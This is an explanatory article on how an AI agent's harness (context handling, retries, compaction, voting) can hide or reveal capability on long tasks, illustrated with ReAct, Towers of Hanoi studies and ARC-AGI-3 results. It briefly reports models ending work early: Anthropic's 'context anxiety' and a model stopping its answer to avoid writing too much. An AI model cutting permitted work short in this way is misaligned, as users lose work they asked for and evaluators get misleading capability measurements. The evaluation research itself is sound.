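# How the Test Setup Can Hide an AI Agent's Capability in Long Tasks

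## What a harness is, and the claim about it

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Here, the model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on tasks such as repairing software or attacking a practice computer network, partly to learn how useful or dangerous a model could be. Every such test also involves a harness (some authors say scaffold), the layer of software between the model and the task. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and determines what happens after an error.

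The harness makes a failure harder to interpret. On a task of many dependent steps, an agent may score zero because the model lacks the skill, or because the harness dropped important information halfway through or ended the run at the first mistake.

### From text to action

To open a file or run a command, a language model must write a request in a fixed format that other software recognises. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a small program that computes averages and fails one of its twelve tests. One cycle of the agent's loop then runs as follows.

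1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of tools, the permissions that apply, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model produces a reply. Here the reply is a request to use the command line, together with the command that runs the tests.
3. The harness recognises the request and runs the command.
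4. The command prints an error: the program divides by zero when the list of numbers is empty. The harness adds the request and the error message to the end of the context and sends everything to the model again.

In the following cycles, the model asks to read the file, then to change a line, then to run the tests again. When all twelve pass, it writes an ordinary message reporting the repair. Because this message contains no tool request, Codex treats the work as finished. Real repairs take more steps. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives an example in which the agent reads several files, edits the code, fixes a problem found by an automatic style checker and runs the tests three times.

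A proposed action is only text. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that somebody or something still has to check it, carry it out and observe the result. If the harness misreads the format or cuts the command off too early, even a correct proposal fails.

Codex also sends the whole conversation with each request, so the server does not have to store it. The model can see its own earlier reasoning only because the harness includes it in the next request. The context therefore grows with every cycle, but the model has a fixed context window, which limits how much text, including its own reply, it can take into account at once. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes and use up the window. At some point the harness has to leave out or shorten some of the text.

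The repair task has four components. The table's definitions of harness and environment follow the glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Models process text as tokens, which are fragments of words.

| | What it is | What it contributes to the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model | Works out from the error message that an empty list causes the crash, and writes the corrected line |
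| Harness | Everything around the model that lets it carry out the task: prompts, tools, memory, control logic, retries | Offers the command line, runs the commands, returns the error message, keeps the record, ends the run |
| Environment | What the agent acts on | The folder with the program and its tests, and the terminal |
| Budget | The tokens, turns, time, money or attempts that a run may use | For example, thirty cycles and ten minutes |

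The line between the harness and the budget is partly a matter of convention. Guo and colleagues treat budget control as part of the harness. Retries (further attempts at a failed step or a whole task) involve both, since the harness contains the code that tries again and the budget caps how often. The distinction is still useful because an evaluator can double the time limit without changing the software.

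A test also needs software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "evaluation harness" and the layer around the model the "agent harness". Here, "harness" on its own means the agent harness. In the repair task, the evaluation harness would run the twelve tests again after the agent had stopped. The agent's closing message does not count, just as a booking agent's claim to have reserved a flight does not count unless the reservation is in the airline's database.

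### ReAct, the simplest loop

Evaluators usually start from a design called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model mix two kinds of output. Actions query or change the environment. "Thoughts" are notes in plain language, which change nothing outside but remain in the context for later steps. At step *t* the model chooses its next action on the basis of the context

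*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. In words, the model receives everything that has happened so far, in order. A thought simply joins the list. The basic loop does not summarise the record, check the work or step in when an action fails; it passes the failure back and leaves the rest to the model.

Even this small amount of structure affected scores. The original paper included tests on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. Some games take an expert more than fifty steps. Yao and colleagues ran Google's PaLM-540B, without further training, on 134 games. With the best of six prompts, the ReAct agent succeeded in 71% of them. The best agent that could act but not write thoughts succeeded in 45%, and the researchers saw it lose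 track of the state of the household.

Whether the thoughts caused the improvement is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the tasks to be solved. It finds that trivial changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, disrupt the results. The worked examples are also part of the harness, so even on this explanation the setup affected the score. But a gain may not come from the feature the designers had in mind.

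ReAct also has a characteristic failure. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues often saw the model get stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They classed these runs as reasoning errors, a category that made up 47% of the failures they examined by hand, against 16% when the model reasoned without acting. A more elaborate harness could detect the repetition and interrupt it. The researchers suspected that the cause was their method of generating text, which always took the most probable next token. A failed run alone does not show whether the problem lies in the model, the missing safeguard or this technical setting.

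ReAct is still a reasonable choice. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the British government's AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, describes it as the most common agent design and the baseline for judging more complex ones. The institute adds that hand-tuning an agent to do better across varied tasks can be surprisingly hard. But Inspect's version goes beyond the bare loop. It runs until the model calls a special tool to submit its answer, and if the model stops requesting tools, the harness prompts it to continue. Evaluators can switch the submission tool off, in which case the run ends as soon as a reply contains no tool request. They can also allow further submissions after a wrong answer, though the default is none. Two evaluators who both report a "ReAct agent" may therefore have run rather different tests.

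### The claim as OpenAI published it

OpenAI made the strong version of the claim about harnesses on 29 May 2026, in its playbook for outside organisations that test its models. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. OpenAI argued that when trajectories are long, the harness can change the measured level of performance, and can even "determine whether the capability that's being assessed appears in the evaluation at all".

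OpenAI gives the example of a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions. It says such a harness may let a model finish a task of many steps that the same model never completes in a simpler one. State is whatever carries over from earlier steps, including the condition of the environment, saved files and the agent's record of its work. In the averages program, an agent with preserved state would still have a record at step 200 of which line it changed at step 12. The harness would also rerun a command that failed because the machine was briefly busy.

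OpenAI offers the example as a possibility, without naming a model or task or giving the number of runs in either harness. The same post reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter version. That result is an improvement rather than a change from zero to success, so the post's evidence does not fully support the sentence about capabilities that never appear.

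OpenAI also has an interest in the argument because it builds the models under test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside experts to test them partly to foster trust. The playbook asks those who measure the capabilities of OpenAI's models to include at least a baseline run in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A company that sells models gains from high scores, and it can use the argument to answer any low one. But its incentives are mixed, since a high score on a test of dangerous skills is a reason for restrictions. It is sensible to check the argument on its merits, and people with no stake in OpenAI support parts of it.

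### The argument in four premises

OpenAI does not set the argument out step by step. A reconstruction needs four premises:

1. A test observes a model, a harness and a budget together.
2. Long tasks need functions that a harness may or may not supply, such as keeping track of the work and recovering from errors.
3. Without those functions, success can become too rare to observe.
4. A claim about capability reaches beyond the one setup that the evaluator tested.

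Therefore a score of zero in one setup does not show that the model lacks the capability, although the model may be unable to do the task.

Hardly anyone disputes that a test measures the model and harness in combination. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) express this formally in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. At each step *t*, the model receives *c*(*s*ₜ) rather than the state *s*ₜ itself, where *c* is the function by which the harness selects and arranges what to pass on. In ReAct, *c* returns the whole record of the run.

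A harness's effect on a score is hard to isolate afterwards. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the tasks and the grading and moved to a less restrictive harness. Because the increase reflects both changes, we can't tell from it how much the original harness had lowered the score.

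Guo and colleagues divide the work of a harness into six parts: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop (including retries and stopping), executing actions, storing state, and checking results. The twelve-test repair barely requires storing state or checking results, but a job of several hundred steps probably requires both, because the record outgrows the context window and a command eventually fails.

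One objection is that a strong enough model will perform the harness's functions itself. Given a command line, it can write notes to a file and rerun a command that failed. Zhang and colleagues answer that harnesses have become more elaborate as models have improved. That answer is not very strong, because developers may add features to gain a few points or save money even when the model could succeed without them. Guo and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly train planning, checking and recovery into the models themselves. It therefore seems likely that harnesses will need to supply fewer functions for some tasks, and that a bare harness that causes one model to score zero may not do so with the next. Some functions will still be needed, since even a model that keeps its own notes depends on a harness that lets it write files and read them again.

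The argument depends most on the claim that missing functions in a harness can make success too rare to observe, and OpenAI gives no numbers for this. Evidence of lower scores is not enough to support it. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 software repairs in a minimal harness, with a limit of 50 steps and no retries, context compression or error recovery. Each model still solved more than half. The argument requires tasks on which the same missing functions push the success rate close to zero. Whether such tasks exist depends on the number of steps, the chance of error at each step and the chance of correcting an error.

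In Anthropic's experience, when a current model fails every one of many trials at a task, the task itself is usually broken. For instance, the grader may expect a file in a location that the instructions don't give. This is another reason a score of zero may not show that the model lacks the capability, but improving the agent's harness would not fix a broken task.

The remaining premise is about what evaluators mean by their results. If an evaluator reports only that an agent failed in a particular harness within thirty cycles, success in a better harness would not contradict the report. OpenAI accordingly calls for the strongest credible setup when evaluators make claims about capability, and treats comparisons between models differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies including ones from Britain, the United States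 and the European Union, makes the same distinction in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to define in advance what they intend to measure, because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

For claims about what a model can do, the Network recommends elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's abilities before measuring them. Without it, a test may miss abilities that the model has but does not show under default settings. The Network leaves agent tests largely to other documents, though it considers many of the guide's practices applicable to such tests. It also warns that evaluators can fit the setup so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

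## How small errors at each step add up to a score of zero

An agent can get most steps of a task right and still almost never finish it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent carries out each one correctly with probability 0.8, and a single mistake ruins the run. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115,

or about 1.2%. An evaluator who runs this agent ten times will see no success at all in about 89% of cases, because (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

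Now suppose the harness allows up to three tries at each step. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Each step succeeds with probability 0.992, and the whole task with probability 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. The model and its chance of getting any single try right are the same in both cases.

How much a bare harness hides the agent's ability depends on how reliable each step is. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability, always with 20 steps.

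| Chance of getting a step right | Task success in one pass | Chance that ten runs show no success | Task success with up to three tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 99% | 58% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 89% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 27% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1% | over 99% |

At a per-step reliability of 0.95, an evaluator would almost always see at least one success, even without retries. The bare harness would understate what the agent can do, but it wouldn't produce a zero. A score of zero becomes a risk again in longer tasks, because the same reliability over 100 steps gives a success rate of about 0.6%.

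The assumption that one mistake ruins the run is a strong one. In Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness, models solved more than half of the software repairs, with a limit of 50 steps each. If every repair had taken all 50 steps and any mistake had meant failure, the models would have needed a reliability of nearly 0.99 per step. It seems more likely that they made mistakes and then fixed them, since even a minimal harness returns error messages. The arithmetic applies most directly to tasks on which the agent cannot fix its mistakes.

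### Retrying a step and keeping finished work

The 85% figure depends on the agent being able to try again and on a failed try leaving the finished steps intact. A harness can provide either of these without the other.

Take an agent with unlimited tries, in a harness that sends it back to the first step after every failure. It finishes only when it gets all *n* steps right in a row. Write *E*ₙ for the average number of step attempts this takes, and *p* for the chance of getting a step right. To complete *n* steps in a row, the agent must first complete *n* − 1 and then make one more attempt. If that attempt fails, it starts over. This gives *E*ₙ = (*E*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/*p*, and therefore

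*E*ₙ = (1 − *p*ⁿ) / (*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)).

If an agent completes each step with probability *p* = 0.8 and any failure sends it back to the start, a 20-step task takes about 429 step attempts on average. If the harness keeps the finished steps, each step takes 1/*p* = 1.25 attempts on average and the whole task takes 25.

When a run has a fixed limit on step attempts, this difference in the number of attempts needed can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose the limit is 30. An agent that keeps its finished work needs 20 correct attempts in any order and succeeds about 97% of the time. An agent that restarts needs 20 correct attempts in a row and succeeds about 3.5% of the time. In an evaluation of ten runs, an agent would nearly always succeed nine or ten times with the harness that keeps finished work, but would fail all ten runs about 70% of the time with the harness that restarts.

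Both agents may retry as often as the budget allows, so permission to retry doesn't explain the difference between them. With a larger budget of 1,000 step attempts, the restarting agent would finish about 91% of the time. Whether an evaluator records a zero therefore depends on both the lost work and the budget. The same harness can seem merely wasteful under a large budget but seem to make success impossible under a small one.

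### What ten failures rule out

An evaluator doesn't know the true success rate and has to infer it from the runs. If the rate is *q*, then *N* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. A 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*).

For ten runs without a success, the bound is about 26%, so by this conventional standard they do not rule out an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time. After 100 failures the bound is about 3%, and for larger numbers of runs it is approximately 3/*N*. In the worked example, where the true rate in one pass is 1.2%, an evaluator would need 259 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

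The bound assumes independent runs. If a broken grader rejects every answer, the ten failures share a cause and provide little more evidence than one failure would.

More runs also improve only the estimate for the setup in use. Ten thousand runs in the one-pass harness would establish the 1.2% success rate quite precisely, but they would not show that the same model reaches 85% with three tries per step, so an evaluator could still underestimate the model.

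### When another try helps

Retries help as much as calculated only if three conditions hold. First, something must detect the failure, or the agent will carry on from a faulty step. Second, the failure must be reversible. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file gains little from trying again. Third, the next try's chance of success must not depend on the earlier failure.

The last condition has a large effect on the result. A command that failed because the machine was briefly busy may well work the second time, but a model that has misread the instructions may repeat its mistake on every try. If a quarter of the first-try failures in the example repeat on every try, the agent still gets 80% of steps right at the first try, so its success rate in one pass is unchanged. But three tries per step now raise the task's success rate to only about 33%, instead of 85%, and unlimited tries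 cannot raise it above 36%.

If one step has a success probability of zero, k tries at that step still give 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ = 0, so the probability for the whole task is zero too. The average across steps can hide this. An agent with nineteen steps at 0.84 and one at zero averages about 0.8, but another agent with the same average might have some chance of success at every step. In a one-pass harness, both would usually score zero in ten runs. Retries would raise only the second agent's score. The first agent's runs would then tend to fail at the impossible step, so the evaluator would know which step to examine.

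Noticing failures can itself be unreliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, worked out the effect for a harness that controls robots. A coding agent can run a test and read whether it passed, but a robot that closes its gripper receives no message telling it whether it has grasped the cup. Their harness therefore includes an evaluator, a component that judges each attempt, and the judgement is correct with probability α. The harness allows up to *k* attempts and tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure. The chance that a step ends in a recognised success is then

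*p*\* = *p*α(1 − *r*ᵏ)/(1 − *r*), where *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α.

Here *r* is the chance that an attempt triggers a retry, either because the evaluator rejects a success or because it detects a failure. For the step to end well on a given attempt, every earlier attempt must have triggered a retry, and this one must succeed and pass the evaluator.

With a perfect evaluator and three attempts, the formula gives 0.992, as in the worked example. With an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.956, and the 20-step task succeeds about 41% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the task's success rate only to about 58%, because the evaluator sometimes accepts a failed attempt and the agent then moves on without retrying.

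If the evaluator is no better than a coin toss, three attempts give a 0.7 chance of success per step, which is worse than the 0.8 from one attempt without an evaluator. The chance drops because the formula counts a real success as lost if the evaluator rejects it on the final attempt. If the harness kept the result of the last attempt instead, the chance would be 0.8, the same as with no retries.

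Wang and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. They consider this conservative because a well-designed harness diagnoses the failure and adjusts the next attempt. They acknowledge that naive repetition may do worse than the formula predicts, so the assumption is conservative only where the diagnosis works. For software, they take α to be close to 1, which is reasonable when a command crashes but less so when a program passes an incomplete set of tests.

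### How finely to divide the task

So far the steps have been given in advance. In practice, somebody often has to decide how to divide a task, and a poor division can cause failures of its own. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, derive an upper limit on success for a harness that sets an agent a series of subgoals:

P(success) ≤ exp(−Σₜ [ηₜ + max(0, ρₜ − log *M*ₜ)]).

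The sum runs over the stages of the task. The term ηₜ is a loss that occurs at every stage, however well the harness chooses the subgoals. *M*ₜ is the number of moves the agent may make at stage *t*, and ρₜ measures the mismatch between the progress the harness requires and the progress the agent can reliably make in *M*ₜ moves. ρₜ grows with the square of the difference between the two and is smaller when the agent's moves vary more in size.

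If the probability of landing near the subgoal is at most *e*^(−ρ) when stopping after any given number of moves, then a budget of *M* moves raises that limit to at most *M* × *e*^(−ρ). The logarithm comes from this factor of *M*. Going from one move to four can therefore quadruple a one-in-a-million chance, but success remains very unlikely. Progress from these moves adds up within a stage, whereas each retry in the worked example is a fresh attempt at the same thing.

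A simulation in the same paper illustrates the limits with an agent that has to reach a total of 100 by adding numbers. In one version, each move adds between 4 and 8, and the agent may make four moves per stage and must land within 2 of each subgoal. Four moves add at most 32, so a plan with two stages of 50 is impossible. In a plan with twenty stages of 5, a single move of 8 overshoots the subgoal. When the researchers used four stages of 25 and raised the move budget from one to ten, success rates rose at first and then levelled off, because the remaining failures came from overshooting, which extra moves could not undo.

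The formula is an upper limit, so it can rule out good results from some harnesses but can't guarantee them from any. The researchers also tested the idea on 32 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. One language model wrote plans of one to ten steps and another carried them out. The success rate rose up to six steps and then declined. They ran each task only once at each plan length, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the result suggests that dividing a task into more steps can lower a score as well as raise it.

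### The Towers of Hanoi

Two experiments from 2025 tested language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose length researchers can set exactly. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

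In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the puzzle to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had to return the complete list of moves in one reply, without using tools. A simulator then checked the list, and one wrong move meant failure. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 replies per model for each puzzle size.

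Claude was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail badly at seven or eight, and with more disks their success rates fell to nearly zero. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. Putting a correct algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt made no meaningful difference.

A small, steady error rate would produce much of this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and collapsed at nine. That success rate corresponds to getting each move right about 99.3% of the time. At that rate, a model would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and ten disks about 0.1% of the time, so 25 replies for ten disks would most likely all fail.

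But a steady error rate does not explain everything. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had much of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit in the models' reasoning. They argued that random sampling was not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when it always chose the most probable next token. Choosing tokens this way removes the randomness but not the model's other errors, so small errors could still have added up.

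#### The dispute over output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. In an early version, Lawsen assumed that the models wrote out the full list of moves at every stage of their reasoning and would therefore run out of tokens at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that the models did not write out the full list each time, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, a list for twelve disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, but a list for thirteen takes about 82,000 and exceeds it.

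In the corrected comment, Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, but argues that the models chose to cut long answers short. Lawsen cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid writing too much. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy, but describes the test as preliminary and doesn't give the number of trials.

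In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They replied that the remaining failures occurred well within the token limit and that the first wrong move usually came early in the list of moves. The available evidence favors them on this point. The token limit guarantees a zero at thirteen disks or more, but it can't explain a wrong move at step 100 of a ten-disk puzzle. Lawsen's programming test still suggests that the models knew the method, and giving them a ready-made algorithm didn't help. Both results suggest that the difficulty lay in carrying out a long series of moves, which is the part of the work a harness can most easily support.

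Lawsen made a stronger objection to another puzzle in the study, in which groups of people cross a river. Some of the larger versions had no solution with the boat provided, so every model could only score zero on them. Apple's researchers dropped those versions too, but noted that the models mostly failed at much smaller sizes.

#### A million moves without an error

Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a complete solution for twenty disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model without the long chain of thought, in a harness called MAKER. Each call was for a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with its next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

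At each step the harness collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then accepted that answer. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, because these were more often wrong. The error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for short replies and about one in ten for very long ones.

Voting needs no evaluator to recognise mistakes. Instead, it relies on the correct answer being the most common one. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *d* votes, the correct answer wins with probability

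1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ).

In the 20-step task with 0.8 accuracy per step, requiring a lead of three votes raises accuracy to about 0.985 per step and gives a 73% chance of completing the whole task. Voting helps much more when the model is already reliable. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is effectively zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. If the model is right less than half the time at each step, voting makes the results worse because it favours the wrong answer.

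These figures again assume that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

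| | Shojaee and colleagues | Meyerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Work per call | The whole list of moves | One move |
| Position of the disks | The model keeps track of it | The harness passes it on after each move |
| Strategy | Supplied in some tests, with little effect | Supplied in every call |
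| Correction of errors | None by the harness | At least three replies per step, with voting |
| Result | Near zero beyond about eight or nine disks | Twenty disks, with no errors |

The comparison is not controlled, because the models, the prompts and the amount of computation all differ. MAKER made more than three million calls for its one full run. The single-reply format may also help a model in one way. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) suggests that a model writing out a whole solution may partly recall it from its training data, which it can't do as directly when it has to choose each move from the current position.

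The measured error rates make it possible to roughly separate the effects of MAKER's two main features, passing on the position and voting. The rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased, which suggests that passing on the position kept later moves from becoming harder than earlier ones. With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, a harness that only passed on the position would solve ten disks about 36% of the time. The reasoning models Apple tested had already collapsed at that size. Without voting, the harness would still almost never solve twenty disks.

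The puzzle is unusually well suited to being divided into steps and solved by voting, whether or not success by voting shows the model's own ability. The position fits in a few lines, the researchers knew in advance how to divide the work, and each step had one correct answer under the strategy they supplied. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models also had to work out how to divide the problem into steps, but they leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

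## What the agent can still remember after many steps

The Towers of Hanoi suits a harness that makes a separate call to the model for every move, because the information needed for the next move fits in a few lines. Few tasks need so little information. At step 300 of a large software repair, an agent may need an error message from step 20 that nobody could have known would matter later. Once the record of earlier steps outgrows the context window, the harness determines what the model still receives.

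### Fitting a long record into the window

Harnesses use several methods, often in combination.

| Method | What the model receives afterwards | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The most recent part of the record | Everything before the cut, however important |
| Compaction | A short version of the earlier record, followed by the new steps | Details that the short version omits or gets wrong |
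| Notes | Passages that the model wrote in order to keep them | Whatever the model did not write down |
| Files | Access to a folder or stored log that the model can search | Nothing in storage, but the model may fail to look, or look in the wrong place |
| Fresh start with a handover | An empty window and a note on the state of the work and the next steps | Everything that the note leaves out |

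Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Under truncation, the window contains roughly the last 200 steps. A fact from step 12 stays there word for word until about step 212, then disappears. The task's instructions would disappear too, unless the harness stored them separately.

Now suppose the harness replaces the record with a 10,000-token summary whenever the window fills. It writes the first summary after 200 steps and another every 190 steps, for a total of five in a 1,000-step task. If each summary independently keeps a given fact with probability *r*, the fact survives *j* summaries with probability *r*ʲ. A fact from the beginning has a 77% chance of surviving all five if *r* = 0.95, and a 33% chance if *r* = 0.8.

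This calculation treats every fact alike, but a good summary is more likely to keep the facts the task needs. A summary can also preserve a mistake, such as a wrong conclusion that the task is impossible.

The record can also differ in the kinds of text it includes. Reasoning models write private reasoning before each visible reply, and some harnesses pass only the replies back. The record then shows the model what it did but not why. In the repair of the averages program, the record might show that the agent changed line 14, but not that it had considered changing line 9 and rejected the idea because another file depends on that line. Twenty steps later, the agent might change line 9 after all.

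A harness that retains reasoning sends the model's private reasoning back to it along with its replies. The evaluator may never see this reasoning, since some companies hide it and let the harness refer to it only by an identifier.

### Compaction and fresh starts in long coding runs

Anthropic describes how one of its engineers chose between compaction and fresh starts. The engineer wanted Claude models to build whole applications over several hours without human help. On long jobs, the models tended to lose coherence as the context window filled. Some also began wrapping up work too early as they approached what they treated as the window's limit, a tendency Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

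With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone did not solve the problem, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still tend to finish early. The harness therefore cleared the context window completely and started a new agent. One agent first divided the product description into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left a structured handover for the next session. This kept the work going, but it made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens. It also required each handover to contain enough information for the next agent to continue.

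Claude Opus 4.5 largely no longer ended its work early, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts and ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The best method therefore depended on the model. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4.5 on such jobs with compaction alone would probably have underestimated it, while fresh starts would have added overhead with little benefit for Opus 4.5. Anthropic concludes that every component of a harness assumes something about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. This evidence comes from engineering experience rather than a controlled comparison, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect on a test score would be.

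Compaction also accounts for GPT-5.5's better results on simulated cyberattacks, which OpenAI ran in practice networks called cyber ranges. The attacks require long sequences of tool use, and compaction preserved relevant context as the interaction grew longer. OpenAI concludes that, for certain models, a harness without compaction causes under-elicitation, meaning that the model performs well below its capability in the test. This evidence comes from one model on its developer's own tests.

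### The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

More detailed evidence comes from a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so there is no time pressure.

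Nobody tells the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game what the keys do or how to win. In cd82, one of the games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, then use both to reproduce a target picture. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player who forgets the rules between moves has to discover them again.

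Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. It divided the games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play
- 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores of commercial models
- 55 fully private games, which it reserves for its competition

The score measures how efficiently the player acts. If a strong but representative human player needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

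(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Private reasoning does not count as action. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that passes only the first level can score at most 1/21, or about 5%. The overall score is the average across games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, when ARC Prize published the benchmark.

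### Two changes to the harness

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness was deliberately plain. It gave the model no tools and told it that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But the reply did not include the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded this reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

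The harness also truncated the conversation, dropping the oldest messages when it exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, a 64 by 64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so the window holds at most 42 complete grids. The last level of some games takes more actions than that. ARC Prize mentions one level that takes people about 50 actions, and an agent that is still exploring will usually need more. By the end of such a level, the agent could no longer see the start of the level.

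OpenAI ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that retained its reasoning and used compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game and so reasoned less before each move.

Because the ratio is squared, an agent could roughly triple its score without solving any more levels, by using about 40% fewer actions on the same ones (1/0.6² ≈ 2.8). Some of the threefold gain probably came from efficiency, since an agent that remembers its experiments doesn't have to repeat them.

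In at least one game, however, the new harness let the model get further. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the game's first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. This is close to what OpenAI described in its earlier claim that a harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. But OpenAI picked the game as an illustration, so the result does not show how often this happens.

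OpenAI gives a single score for both changes, so their separate contributions are unknown. The engineer at Anthropic had a similar problem when simplifying a coding harness. After removing many components at once, the engineer could not tell which ones had mattered, and then removed them one at a time.

#### Scores from different sets of games

Press reports and OpenAI's own article also mention an official score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That score comes from the semi-private games, whereas the 38.3% comes from the public ones. The right comparison for 38.3% is the 13.3% that the model scored on the public games in the official harness. The harness therefore accounts for a factor of slightly less than three, whereas comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would suggest an almost fivefold rise.

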